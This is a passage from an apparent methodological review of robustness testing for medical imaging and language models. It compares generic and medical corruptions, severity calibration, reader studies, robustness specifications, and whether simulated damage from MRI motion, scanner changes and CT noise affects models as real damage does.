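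### Do medical corruptions do more damage than generic ones?

This effort is worthwhile only if the specialised faults matter, and Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *MedFM-Robust* that they do. Their benchmark has 40 types of perturbation across eight imaging modalities. Twelve are generic, such as noise, blur and rotation, and 28 are medical, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. They tested foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

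For segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumour, Cui and colleagues report that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations were medical. They conclude that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risks of deployment. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because medical perturbations make up 60 percent of the top 15 but 70 percent of the full benchmark. The segmentation tests also used only 19 of the 40 types, so the top 15 leaves out just four. Depending on what those four were, between 47 and 68 percent of the 19 were medical. A top 15 that is 60 percent medical is therefore about what one would expect if medical and non-medical perturbations did equal damage.

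The average losses are more informative. Cui and colleagues measure the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The table shows how much overlap two segmentation models lost after full retraining on each dataset.

| Dataset | MedSAM, generic | MedSAM, medical | SAM-Med2D, generic | SAM-Med2D, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | .020 | .034 | .029 | .033 |
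| Brain tumours | .022 | .011 | .024 | .017 |
| Glaucoma, optic disc | .011 | .023 | .010 | .018 |
| Glaucoma, optic cup | .007 | .030 | .002 | .007 |
| Endoscopy | .046 | .031 | .042 | .023 |

For both models, medical perturbations did more damage on the skin and glaucoma images, and generic ones did more on the brain scans and endoscopy images. On other tasks, the generic perturbations seem to do more damage. When vision-language models had to draw a box around a structure, compression and Gaussian noise did the most harm, each cutting accuracy by about 33 points. When the models answered questions about images, two kinds of blur did the most harm.

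The specialised faults are necessary because a generic list would have missed the movement artefacts and light reflections that hurt segmentation most. But they can't replace the generic list, and which specialised faults matter depends on the task as well as the modality.

### Setting the strength

Cui and colleagues also tried to give severity levels a unit. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows and averages the results. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. For each perturbation, software searches for the setting that brings the damaged image's SSIM into a preset range, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 down to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Some perturbations never reach level 5.

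Setting severity levels by SSIM takes little effort, is consistent, and makes level 3 blur and level 3 noise comparable in at least one respect. But SSIM doesn't take into account where the disease is. Suppose the only sign of cancer in a mammogram is a cluster of calcium specks that takes up a thousandth of the image. If a corruption erases the cluster and changes nothing else, the similarity falls to about 0 in that thousandth and stays at 1 everywhere else, so the average is 0.999. That change is too small to count even as level 1, although it removes the only sign of cancer. Shifting the whole image slightly to one side can lower the SSIM a lot, but would hardly matter to a radiologist.

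A clinical scale has to come from readers. For example, in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) gave ten radiologists the same 720 breast-screening exams, blurred with a filter that removes fine detail. They used nine blur strengths, including no blur, and measured them in millimetres on the breast. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen strength, because a reader who had already seen a sharper version might remember it.

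Some exams are harder than others and some radiologists are more cautious, so the raw answers do not isolate the effect of the blur. Makino and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which the chance that a reader calls a case malignant is

$$\sigma\left(b_g+\mu_n+\gamma_{s,g}+\nu_{r,g}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term $b_g$ is the starting point for lesion type $g$, $\mu_n$ belongs to the individual exam $n$, and $\nu_{r,g}$ captures the habits of reader $r$. The remaining term, $\gamma_{s,g}$, is the effect of blur at strength $s$ on lesion type $g$. It measures how readily readers call something malignant, so Makino and colleagues separately estimated how well the readers told malignant cases from the rest.

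The subscript $g$ turned out to be essential. The radiologists' performance on microcalcifications (calcium specks) fell steadily as mild blur increased, then levelled off. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, even the strongest blur had almost no effect. The same filter was therefore a serious fault for one kind of cancer and a trivial one for another, although SSIM would probably be about the same for both sets of blurred mammograms. The soft tissue result rests on only 30 malignant cases, but the direction makes sense because masses are larger than calcium specks.

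The obvious objection is that calibration takes too many readings. This study needed 7,200 to calibrate a single corruption. At that rate, the 40 perturbations in MedFM-Robust would need 288,000.

*Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, a study of chest X-ray software, rated the quality of each radiograph from 1 to 5 and recorded the reason when it was poor. A rougher but feasible method would be for a benchmark's makers to have a few radiologists do the same for several dozen images per corruption, then adjust the SSIM bands until level 3 gets a similar rating for each corruption. The ratings would be opinions about quality rather than measured errors, and the radiologists might still miss the lost specks unless they knew what disease to look for. Even so, the ratings would tie the levels to something that matters in a clinic.

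### Checking that the diagnosis survives

Reader studies also help to find the point at which a corruption stops being label-preserving, although that point depends on whether the reader is a person or a model. Makino and colleagues found that networks trained on blurred mammograms coped better with blurred microcalcifications than radiologists did, so the images evidently still contained some of the information. A benchmark that discards every image radiologists cannot read is therefore cautious. It does not penalise a model for missing something invisible, but it also cannot show that the model detects more than a doctor does.

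A perturbation that invalidates the original answer can be easier to overlook in text, because the altered version still reads well. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, define a perturbation as a change to a prompt that preserves the task and the correct answer. They tested four small language models on 300 questions after either inserting a false health claim or replacing medical terms with everyday ones. The false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, even with a warning that evidence did not support them, and the everyday wording lowered it by 1.4.

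One of Zhao and Yang's examples raises a doubt about the definition. In an exam question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the rewriting replaced the names of laboratory tests, and two of the four models switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Zhao and Yang suggest that the new wording broke the link between the question and its answer options. If so, a doctor might have struggled too, and the original answer may no longer have been correct. Software also chose the false claims, largely by matching words, and attached a claim about triage in intensive care to a question about lung cancer survival. A clinician reading the pairs would have caught this.

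Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, did have people with clinical training read the altered texts. They took descriptions of patients and used language models to rewrite them in six ways:

- with the patient's gender swapped
- with signs of gender removed
- in hesitant language
- in colourful language, with exclamations
- as a conversation between a doctor and a patient
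- as a summary of that conversation

Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. No student saw two versions of the same case. The models recommended home care much less often than the students did.

The conversations and summaries had a large effect on the students. With summaries, they recommended home care over 30 percent more often and tests or other resources 20 percent less often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the rewriting may have left out or played down important symptoms. If it did, the correct answer changed, and the models were wrong to keep theirs the same, so their stability is not evidence of robustness. The other is that language models are better than people at interpreting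 text that a language model wrote. Finding out which is true would require comparing the summaries with the originals, symptom by symptom.

Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that changes in gender and style affect models more than people. This is plausible, but the measure they used cannot establish it. They calculated the mutual information between answers to the original and altered texts, which indicates how much one answer reveals about the other:

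$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Here $a$ is the original answer, $b$ is the answer after the change, and each is yes or no. They read higher mutual information as greater stability. But someone who nearly always gives the same answer will have low mutual information, however stable their answers are. An invented example with 100 cases shows this.

| | Yes both times | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No both times | Mutual information |
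|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.18 |
| Model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0.10 |

The clinicians change their answers in 20 cases and the model never does, yet the clinicians get the higher value. The measure misleads most in conditions like those in MedPerturb, where the models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended further resources. A count of changed answers, which Gourabathina and colleagues used for the conversations and summaries, would be better evidence.

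### When to refuse, and robustness specifications

When an image is so badly damaged that no answer is safe, a good radiologist asks for another one, but an ordinary corruption benchmark can't give a model credit for doing the same. Suppose a test has 100 X-rays, 20 of which are unreadable, and two models each get 72 of the 80 readable ones right. The first guesses on the unreadable ones and gets 10 right by luck, so it scores 82 percent. The second refuses to answer them and scores 72 percent if refusals count as errors. The benchmark then ranks the first model higher, although it gave 10 more patients a wrong answer.

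Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, include refusal in their proposal that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations that most need testing. For each situation, the developer should identify what degrades the input and which aspect of performance needs protection. Many existing tests instead allow any change up to a mathematical limit, such as a maximum number of altered letters. Xian and colleagues would prioritise changes that happen in practice. They would test typing errors and distracting medical details before random letters in text, and common scanner artefacts in images.

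One of their two examples is an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans. Its specification covers:

- conversations of up to 15 turns, with comparisons of up to five images
- scanners from the four largest manufacturers
- differences in acquisition, contrast, cropping and resolution
- common imaging artefacts, where the assistant may refuse if the quality is too low
- the major organs, where it may refuse if the image does not look like human anatomy
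- specialised vocabulary, the positions of body parts, and the order in which signs of disease appear
- typing errors, rewordings, off-topic requests and images that are not MRI scans

This is much closer to the work of a radiology department than 15 equally weighted corruptions are. Readers can also use a specification to see what the developer did not test. A hospital whose scanner comes from a fifth manufacturer, for example, can see that the developer did not test that manufacturer's scanners.

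The example is still only an outline, because it doesn't list the "common imaging artefacts" or set a limit for "too low". Xian and colleagues expect developers to turn each item into a few quantitative tests, and want the wider community to endorse the specifications. Radiographers and physicists would have to list the artefacts, and a reader study could supply the limit. The wording is also loose, because "may" permits a refusal without requiring one. A stricter version might require the assistant to refuse whenever two out of three radiologists would ask for a new scan, and to give an answer for at least 98 percent of the scans that they would accept. Without the second condition, an assistant that refused nearly everything could pass.

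Current practice is far from this. Xian and colleagues looked at over 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness tests for 31.4 percent. The most common evidence, for 33.3 percent, was consistent performance on several datasets, which they do not consider rigorous because nobody generally knows how the datasets are related. Only 9.8 percent had been tested on data from external sites, and 3.9 percent on synthetic data. The percentages are consistent with a total of 51 models, in which case 3.9 percent would be two models.

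### Does involving experts make the tests realistic?

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 robustness studies of language models and judged that only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in routine care. Experts from the relevant field took part in 19 of the studies, and five of the other 14 involved medical students or experts from a different or only partly matching field. The review's table of studies shows how expert involvement and plausibility are related.

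| | Plausible | Mixed | Implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from the relevant field | 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Other studies | 3 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 19 | 33 |

The share of plausible studies is 42 percent with matching experts and 21 percent without. Even if experts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about one time in five. More strikingly, over half of the studies with matching experts did not fully meet the standard, although the experts helped with the design in 18 of the 19 rather than only marking the answers. Chang and colleagues think that clinicians should share in the work from defining the problem to interpreting the results, but their categories are too broad to test this.

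The purpose of the studies explains much of this. In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the problem was what Chang and colleagues call intentional misrepresentation, such as hiding instructions in an image or asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right. A doctor would not do this in routine care, but an attacker might, and an oncologist may be the best person to design the attack. Chang and colleagues accept that such tests are essential for finding technical failures, but object to using them as evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

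Chang and colleagues' standard also depends on who the user is. They ask whether a practising clinician could plausibly pose the question. Zhao and Yang complain that robustness tests too often assume an expert user. Chang and colleagues do allow for errors in what patients remember, but they coded a study of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice as intentional misrepresentation, even though small talk is common in consultations.

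Their treatment of MedPerturb is harder to defend. They coded it as implausible because it changes a basic attribute of the patient, and they quote its instruction to "swap the gender in the following text". No clinician would type that into a diagnostic tool, but Gourabathina and colleagues used it only to prepare the texts beforehand with Llama-3-8B, one of the four models they tested. During testing, each model received an ordinary description of a man or a woman, and either could have come from a real clinic. No real patient arrives in both versions, but no patient arrives with both a clean X-ray and a computer-blurred copy either, and the purpose of a corruption test is to compare the two.

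This comparison is useful to a hospital because it shows whether a woman gets the same advice as a man with the same complaint. Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases that involved pregnancy, menstruation, sex-specific organs, or conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer. Some of the remaining diseases may still be more common in one sex, so a different recommendation will occasionally be right. Clinicians should check the pairs for this, but finding such cases would only justify dropping them, not dismissing the test. The code also covers the whole study, including the hesitant patients and the summaries, which don't involve swapping gender.

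### What experts disagree about and what they miss

Chang and colleagues' codes came from two physicians who settled their differences by discussion, and another pair might have assigned some codes differently. Experts also disagree about images. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists look for six findings in 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three. A majority vote improved agreement on every finding, and two rounds of online discussion resolved most disagreements within the panels. Benchmark developers could use the same procedure to decide whether the diagnosis can still be made from a corrupted image. This would make the decision more reproducible, though the panel could still agree on a wrong answer.

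Some questions have no agreed answer. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested how clinicians respond to unsafe AI advice on sepsis, and acknowledges the objection that this kind of treatment has no ground truth. The researchers designed unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive-care doctors validated the scenarios. This is a sensible way to get a usable test, but it favours clear cases, and a tool may have most influence in borderline ones.

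Experts are also better at naming faults they have met before. In the prostate cancer study, Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues were surprised that raising the brightness and contrast hurt the model's performance unusually badly on one of the six datasets. It turned out that the scanner's operator had adjusted it by eye instead of using the manufacturer's calibration. The images presumably looked fine to the operator, so a survey of common artefacts would probably have missed the problem. The team also flipped and rotated the images, because neural networks are known to be sensitive to such changes, and the model made a few more errors. They say these changes are not typical artefacts, so a pathologist who listed only what goes wrong with slides would have left them out.

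The most serious limit of expert judgement is that a change experts consider harmless can make a model less accurate. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues found that pathologists considered the two mildest levels of blur tolerable. At the first level, the model missed 0.7 percent of the tumour images it had previously recognised, and at the second it missed 4.95 percent. If the pathologists had started the severity scale where blur began to bother them, the benchmark would have left out levels at which the model was already missing tumours.

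Makino and colleagues found a larger gap in mammograms. The blur did not affect how well radiologists recognised soft tissue lesions, but it made networks trained on ordinary images clearly worse at recognising them. Training the networks on blurred images removed most of this loss, so the original networks had learned to depend on fine detail that they did not need. Makino and colleagues saw this only because they analysed soft tissue lesions separately from microcalcifications. When the two were pooled, radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust.

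They then asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious areas in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the areas outside the marks hurt the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. A radiologist choosing where to simulate damage would naturally choose the lesion, and so would have missed most of the effect.

Makino and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the networks rely on the borders of a mass, while radiologists look more at its bright interior. If they are right, the networks may fail on women with dense breasts, whose tissue often hides those borders. A radiologist would have had little reason to list mild blur as a dangerous fault for these lesions, but it could be the test that reveals the problem. Experts should therefore decide which changes a model must withstand and at what point a change makes diagnosis impossible, but a benchmark also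 needs a broad automated search among the changes they would consider too slight to matter.

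## Whether simulated damage affects a model as real damage does

After radiologists put mild blur on a list of tests, someone still has to write a program to simulate it. Blur on a bedside X-ray often comes from the patient breathing or shifting during the exposure, and the ribs, heart and diaphragm may each move by a different amount. A simple blur filter blurs the whole image evenly. The fidelity premise is that the filter reduces a model's accuracy about as much as the patient's movement does.

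Simulated damage that looks real to a radiologist may still lack the features that would confuse a network, because radiologists and networks can rely on different details, as they did in the mammogram study. The direct test is to run the same models on real and simulated damage and compare the results. The largest comparisons of roughly this kind use ordinary photographs, because hundreds of trained models and several large labelled collections are available for them.

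### Ordinary photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including 38 corruptions, and others used unaltered photographs from a new source. Researchers had built one of these natural test sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's original test set. People classify the old and new pictures about equally well, but all 78 models trained in the ordinary way did worse on the new ones.

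A model's accuracy on the original pictures predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. As with ImageNet-C, a better score could therefore just mean a more accurate model. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for this by subtracting each model's clean errors, whereas Taori and colleagues ask how far a model exceeds what its original accuracy would lead one to expect. They call this effective robustness:

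$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the new one. The function $\beta$ takes a model's original accuracy and gives the accuracy that ordinary models with that score usually reach on the new set. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line to the 78 ordinary models. If ordinary models that score 80 percent on the original set usually score 70 percent on the new one, a model that scores 80 percent on the original and 73 percent on the new has an effective robustness of 3 points.

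They then calculated effective robustness to corruptions and to ImageNetV2 for the other models, which had been trained with a special robustness technique or on extra data. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.24). Several models were much more accurate on corrupted images than expected but showed little or no gain on the new photographs. The other natural test sets gave similar results.

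Some corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the rest, but training models on those two did not make them noticeably more robust to new datasets. In this testbed, the benefits of training on synthetic changes usually did not carry over to other kinds of change. But a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training pictures, scored 11.2 points above expectation on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects.

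This evidence bears on fidelity only indirectly, because ImageNetV2 isn't a set of blurred or noisy pictures. A blur filter could imitate real blur perfectly and still not predict how a model handles sharp photographs from a new source. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur predicted robustness to real blur very well. The 0.24 counts against the broader claim that an average over many corruptions can stand in for real-world shift in general, which is the kind of claim Imam and colleagues make for MediMeta-C.

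### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Laugros and colleagues suspected that the choice of corruptions was part of the problem. A benchmark with five kinds of noise and one change of colour mostly measures resistance to noise. To find corruptions that duplicate each other, they scored the overlap between them. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one also protects it against the other.

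To calculate the score for corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of a network. One copy, $m_1$, trains on images with $c_1$, another, $m_2$, on images with $c_2$, and the standard copy on clean images only. $R_c^m$ is the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under corruption $c$. The overlap is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

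In an invented example, a standard network keeps 50 percent of its accuracy under noise, a network trained on noise keeps 90 percent, and one trained on blur keeps 70 percent. Training on blur therefore brings half the benefit of training on noise (20 points out of 40). If, under blur, training on noise brings 30 percent of the benefit of training on blur, the overlap between the two corruptions is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4.

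Laugros and colleagues calculated this for every pair among 40 candidate corruptions and used a clustering program to sort the candidates into six categories. Five are spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixed group. They then checked the categories on 21 other models. The models' losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category, compared with 0.10 when they came from different categories.

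They then built thousands of small benchmarks at random from these categories and correlated the models' losses on each with their losses on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. The table shows the average correlation over the five.

| Categories included | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | .668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | .694 |
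| 6 | 1 | 6 | .716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | .720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | .740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | .748 |

Among benchmarks with six corruptions, the correlation rises as the benchmark covers more categories. Adding corruptions while keeping the categories balanced also helps a little. Unbalancing the categories in the 12-corruption benchmarks lowered their average correlation from 0.740 to 0.680. Six corruptions spread well across categories did slightly better than the fifteen in ImageNet-C, an established benchmark that averaged 0.702. Its companion, ImageNet-P, averaged 0.650. On ImageNetV2, however, both established benchmarks beat the new ones, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

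The gains are modest, but they take almost no extra effort, and medical benchmarks could use the same method. MediMeta-C, for example, has seven corruptions, none of which is a spatial transformation or a colour distortion. The categories might come out differently for medical images, since the overlap scores all come from one small network and a hundred classes of everyday objects. Checking this would mean repeating the procedure on X-rays or tissue slides.

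### Why 0.24 and 0.75 can both be right

Laugros and colleagues found correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 for the two established benchmarks on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for corruptions on the same test set. Most of the difference probably arises because Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy.

Three invented models show how much this matters.

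| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost to corruptions | Points lost on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 14 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 11 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 8 |

The two columns of losses have a correlation of 1. But clean accuracy predicts the losses on new photographs just as well, without the corruption test. If ordinary models show the same relationship, all three models have an effective robustness of zero.

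Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the models' clean accuracies were comparable. But their 21 models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt, and networks that differ so much in size usually differ a good deal in clean accuracy. The choice of models probably matters too, since Laugros and colleagues included ordinary networks, which Taori and colleagues left out when calculating the 0.24.

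A hospital will normally know a model's clean accuracy before it looks at the corruption score, so 0.24 is the better guide to how much the corruption score adds. Both figures describe photograph models from 2020 and 2021, and newer models trained on far more data may behave differently.

### Real and simulated movement in MRI

There is much less medical evidence, and some of it lacks the necessary comparison between real damage and a simulation of the same damage. *SURE-VQA* (2024) tested models that answer questions about medical images. On yes-or-no and other closed questions, the models kept up to 96 percent of their performance under image corruptions but only 61 percent on an unfamiliar type of question. The paper concludes that artificial corruptions fail to represent realistic shifts, but no image corruption could be expected to imitate a change in the type of question.

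An MRI scanner builds its picture from measurements taken over several minutes. If the head moves partway through, the early and late measurements no longer fit together, and ripples and ghost images appear in the picture. For *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) scanned eight healthy people four times each in the same machine. Each person lay still for one scan and turned, nodded or shook their head on instruction during the other three. The dataset, PMoC3D, has 24 scans with deliberate movement, plus three in which people moved by accident.

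The researchers made the simulated scans by altering the raw measurements of motion-free brain scans from a public collection, as if the head had turned or nodded between bursts of measurements. They selected eight real and eight simulated scans that looked about equally bad, and corrected all 16 with MotionTTT, a method that estimates the head's position during each burst and compensates for it. One person compared every real scan with every simulated one, without knowing which was which.

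In 75 percent of the 64 comparisons, the corrected real scan clearly had more artefacts left than the corrected simulated one. In the other 25 percent, the two were about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated movement systematically exaggerate how well correction methods work. Their simulation moves the head as a solid block, but real movement also disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, and the brain pulses slightly with each heartbeat.

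The 64 comparisons come from only 16 scans and one judge, so a few real scans that were hard to correct could account for much of the result. MotionTTT's network also learned from the same public collection that supplied the simulated scans, which may partly explain why it did better on them. This overlap cannot fully explain the gap, because an older method that does not learn from a collection of scans also did better on simulated movement in the examples that Wang and colleagues published.

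Wang and colleagues did find simulated movement useful for training a measure of image quality, MoMRISim. They trained it entirely on simulated movement of different strengths, and its ratings of real scans with moderate to severe movement had a correlation of 0.95 with a person's ratings. They also think that simulation can help to compare methods, and that it may be the better choice when the movement is mild. In that case, the scan of the person lying still is a poor standard of comparison because it often has faint artefacts of its own.

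In *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a network to remove movement artefacts using only simulated examples, and another using only real ones. The real examples came from patients whom staff had scanned again within 30 minutes of noticing the artefacts, which gave a spoiled and a good scan of the same head. They then tested how well both copies cleaned up real scans from two Chinese hospitals. Better results have a higher SSIM, the similarity index described earlier, and a lower LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of a neural network.

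| Test hospital | Real pairs | Measure | Trained on simulated | Trained on real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changhai | 160 | SSIM | .569 | .589 |
| Changhai | 160 | LPIPS | .275 | .217 |
| 411 Hospital | 165 | SSIM | .624 | .642 |
| 411 Hospital | 165 | LPIPS | .245 | .195 |

Training on real movement gave better results on all four, apparently with less than a quarter as many examples, since the full training set had 176 real pairs and 784 simulated ones. The advantage in SSIM is small, however, and the simulation was fairly crude. Guo and colleagues added random errors to the phase of the raw measurements and discarded some of the data, whereas a head shifting sideways produces phase errors that follow a regular pattern. A better simulator might well have reduced the difference. After training on both kinds of example, the same network reached an SSIM of .613 and .663 at the two hospitals,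 so the simulated scans probably helped, if only by adding variety.

Both studies concern software that repairs images, and neither tests whether a model makes the right diagnosis. Ripples that remain after correction might not matter to a model looking for a large tumour, but they could hide a small lesion. Repair software may also be unusually sensitive to the simulator's simplifications. MotionTTT assumes that the head moves as a solid block and changes position only between bursts, which is how the simulator moves it. A diagnostic classifier makes no such assumption, so simulation may overstate its performance less, or in a different way.

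### The same tissue on different scanners

Pathologists can get real matched images more easily, because a slide does not move or change between scans. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 tissue slides on five machines from four manufacturers. They took ten regions from each slide and aligned the scans, which gave five images of each of 480 pieces of tissue. When they plotted the colours of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that they looked alike, because differences between patients' tissue hid the differences between machines. When they compared each image with its partner from a reference scanner, nearly all the scanners were clearly distinguishable.

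Ryu and colleagues then tested a network that outlines cancer and the tissue around it. They had trained it on slides from only two of the five scanner models. For each pair of scanners, they used the Dice coefficient to measure how closely the network's outlines of the same tissue matched. The coefficient averaged about 0.85 and was about 0.76 for the worst pair. It measures the network's consistency rather than its accuracy, but when two outlines of the same tissue differ, at least one must be wrong somewhere.

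The network had already been trained on images with artificial blur and noise, but its answers still depended on the scanner. Random changes in colour and contrast during training raised the average match to about 0.87. The best method altered the style of the training images in software and penalised the network for changing its answer when the style changed. This raised the average to 0.90 and the worst pair to 0.85. So software can imitate part of the real difference between scanners well enough to help, though much of the disagreement remained.

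Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025), in *UWarp*, found similar disagreement in a model that predicts whether a breast tumour will disappear completely under chemotherapy. They scanned 50 slides five times each and aligned 100 small patches per slide. Across pairs of scans, the correlation between the model's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 for single patches and from 0.71 to 0.95 for whole slides. For the worst pair, the slide's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.11 on average. A change of that size could easily move a patient's score across a treatment cut-off.

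Two of the five sets of scans came from the same model of scanner at different resolutions. Their whole-slide correlation was 0.93, slightly lower than the 0.95 between one of them and the scans from another manufacturer's machine. A hospital could therefore see a shift of this size without buying a new scanner. The disagreements tended to be largest in patches crowded with cells. A benchmark that checks only the average change over a slide might miss this, and crowded patches may be where a pathologist would look for cancer.

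*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) reports how networks trained to find dividing cells in breast cancer slides from one hospital performed when the scanner changed. Their average F1 score was 0.683 on the scanner they had trained on and 0.359 on other scanners. The abstract gives the second figure as 0.325, but 0.359 appears in the text and matches the average of the six results in the table. Networks that moved from an Aperio scanner to a Hamamatsu scanner scored 0.390, while those that moved the opposite way scored 0.138. Each scanner had different patients' slides, so differences in the tissue may have contributed. Training on a more varied set of older slides raised the average to 0.523. Because these networks are older, the results are not a guide to how much current ones would lose.

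Aubreville also measured how easily a second network could identify the scanner from the first network's internal features. It could do so very easily, but this had almost no relation to how much performance suffered (correlation 0.039). This is another reason to be cautious about Imam and colleagues' plot of a network's internal representations. Even if poor-quality real images had appeared next to the corrupted ones in that plot, the model might not have made the same mistakes on both.

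None of these three studies compared a simulated change of scanner with a real one. In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) tested simulated changes only, using noise, blur, lower resolution and changes in contrast and brightness to represent differences between scanners. Basu measured how well SAM, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, outlines the spleen in 1,051 CT slices. The average Dice coefficient always changed by less than 0.01, and Basu concludes that SAM is stable under moderate shifts in CT.

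In eight of the ten conditions, the simulated damage slightly improved the outlines. The stronger blur raised the average score from 0.9145 to 0.9221, probably because, as Basu suggests, it smoothed away noise already in the scans. A less suitable scanner would be very unlikely to improve a model's outlines in most cases. Basu also gave SAM a box drawn tightly around the correct answer, which leaves less room for error. The result shows that these filters do little harm to SAM when it is given such a box. Their resemblance to a change of scanner is an assumption that could have been tested by scanning a few dozen patients on two machines. Basu explicitly makes no general claim that SAM is ready for clinical use.

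### Simulators that follow the physics

The best case for simulation comes from CT, where physicists understand well how noise arises. A CT scanner counts the X-ray photons that pass through the body at many angles and calculates a cross-section from the counts. At a lower dose, fewer photons arrive and the counts fluctuate more, especially behind bone. The calculation spreads each error along a line through the image, so the noise looks streaky, and its strength varies with the patient's anatomy. Gaussian noise in a typical corruption benchmark has neither property, because the benchmark adds an independent random number to each pixel of the finished image.

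A physics-based simulator adds the fluctuations to the counts, then runs the normal calculation. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness* (2023), a paper on a network that classifies CT images, compared simulated noise with noise from actual scans at the same low exposure. The patterns looked similar, and maps of the noise strength, each based on 20 noise images, followed the anatomy in both cases. The first four moments of the noise, which describe its average, spread, lopsidedness and tendency to extreme values, all agreed to within 2 percent.

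This is strong evidence that a simulator can produce realistic noise, but moments describe how often each noise value occurs, not where. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a noise image would remove the streaks but leave all four moments unchanged. The paper acknowledges that statistical agreement between real and simulated noise is difficult to measure. Realistic simulated noise makes a diagnostic model much more likely to make the same mistakes as it would on real noise, but does not guarantee it.

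Building such a simulator involves many choices. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (2024) searched for the photon count at which simulated scans were as noisy as real ones. The best setting was 200 by one measure of image quality and 300 by SSIM. The researchers chose 200, but a benchmark that relied on SSIM would have simulated 50 percent more photons, and therefore milder noise. Their simulator also assumed that all photons have the same energy, which is not true of a real X-ray tube.

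Benchmark makers often cannot use this kind of simulator because it needs the scanner's raw measurements, and public datasets usually contain only finished images. *RIQE* (2026), which proposes a way to rate the quality of CT images, used reduced-dose scans with noise added to the raw measurements, but only from one manufacturer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used the simpler method of adding noise to finished images to test a model that detects lung nodules. The simulated lower dose lowered the model's sensitivity by about 4 percentage points, and slices 5 mm thick lowered it by 19.

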